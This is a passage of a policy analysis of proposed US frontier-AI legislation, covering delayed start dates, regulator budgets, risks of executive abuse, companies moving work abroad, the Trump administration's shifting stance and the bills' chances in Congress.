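Most of the SAFE AI Act would start 18 months after it became law, and Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If AI capability doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold during the delay, or sixfold at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. Companies would also know how long they had to finish whatever the regulator might forbid.

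A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, as the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules showed. The Commerce Department's testing centre also has a tiny budget. Trahan's office put it at $15 million in June, while *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) puts it at about $10 million, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs.

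The emergency power fills only part of the gap. To use it, the Commerce Secretary would have to know that a model was dangerous, and the evaluators best placed to find out would not yet be inside the companies. Congress could start the simplest duties first, such as incident reporting, which requires no technical standard.

Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, suggests default rules that take effect if an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned companies from putting certain wastes in the ground unless the Environmental Protection Agency set treatment standards in time. An AI law could forbid the release of the largest models until standards were ready, which would give companies a reason to help the regulator finish. Senator Mark Kelly's framework, which Kornbluh also describes, would give expert agencies six months to define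 levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each.

### Power for the executive branch

All three regulatory bills would give a president's appointees power over some of the most valuable companies in the world. An official could delay a critic's model and approve a supporter's, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes that fear realistic. Making the regulator independent would help less than it once would have, because the Supreme Court has let presidents fire the heads of most independent agencies at will.

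The usual safeguard is to let companies go to court, but Anthropic waited almost six months for its first final ruling, and a developer whose model was blocked for that long could lose its lead even if it won the case. Amodei suggested listing the dangers that justify an order. Congress could also require written reasons and give judges a short deadline to rule. Independent testers would make it harder to invent a danger, which is one argument for using them, as the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would, instead of government evaluators.

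Officials can also abuse such a law by doing nothing. A Commerce Secretary who opposed regulation could decline to block any model or set any limit on growth. Kornbluh wants citizens and state attorneys general to be able to sue to enforce the rules, as they can under some existing laws. Leaving state laws in place is another protection, because a state such as California could act if the federal government would not.

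### Moving the work abroad

Companies might respond to strict rules by training models in other countries. Congress can deter this by regulating what companies sell in the United States, wherever they built it. The July FRONTIER Act took this approach, covering any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Few companies would give up American customers to avoid an audit, and moving large data centres and their staff would take years.

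Internal use is harder to regulate, because a foreign company could train a powerful model and use it for research without selling it to Americans. Foreign developers could also publish models for anyone to download, and then no company would need an American licence to supply them. A ban gives companies a stronger reason to leave the United States than a test does, since a company that passes a test can still sell its product. Sanders and Casar would respond with export controls and international agreements, but their ban would bind American companies before any agreement existed.

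### The administration's position and the bills' prospects

The Trump administration spent its first year opposing state AI laws and playing down the risks. Bullock says this changed in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. On 14 September Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed an accord on frontier safety with leading AI executives, which Kornbluh says was only "morally binding".

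In October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*, October 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*, November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*, November 2026).

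His officials have gone further than those words suggest. The SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Kornbluh stresses that the government's testing of models is voluntary and secret, while Hashim and colleagues think Schiff's licensing bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Both could be right, because a company that depends on government contracts and goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. Any restraint this produces depends on the president, who has changed his tone several times in one autumn.

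Congress has been slow to vote on AI bills. Eleven cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

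Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the chances of hearings and committee votes. Most bills still need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the four with sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican. It is least clear how the superintelligence ban could pass, though Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon already both oppose data centres.

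Supporters could try adding AI rules to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The one it passed in December 2025 included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Trump would probably be more willing to sign a bill that wrote his own officials' testing and auditing into law than one that limited how fast AI could improve.
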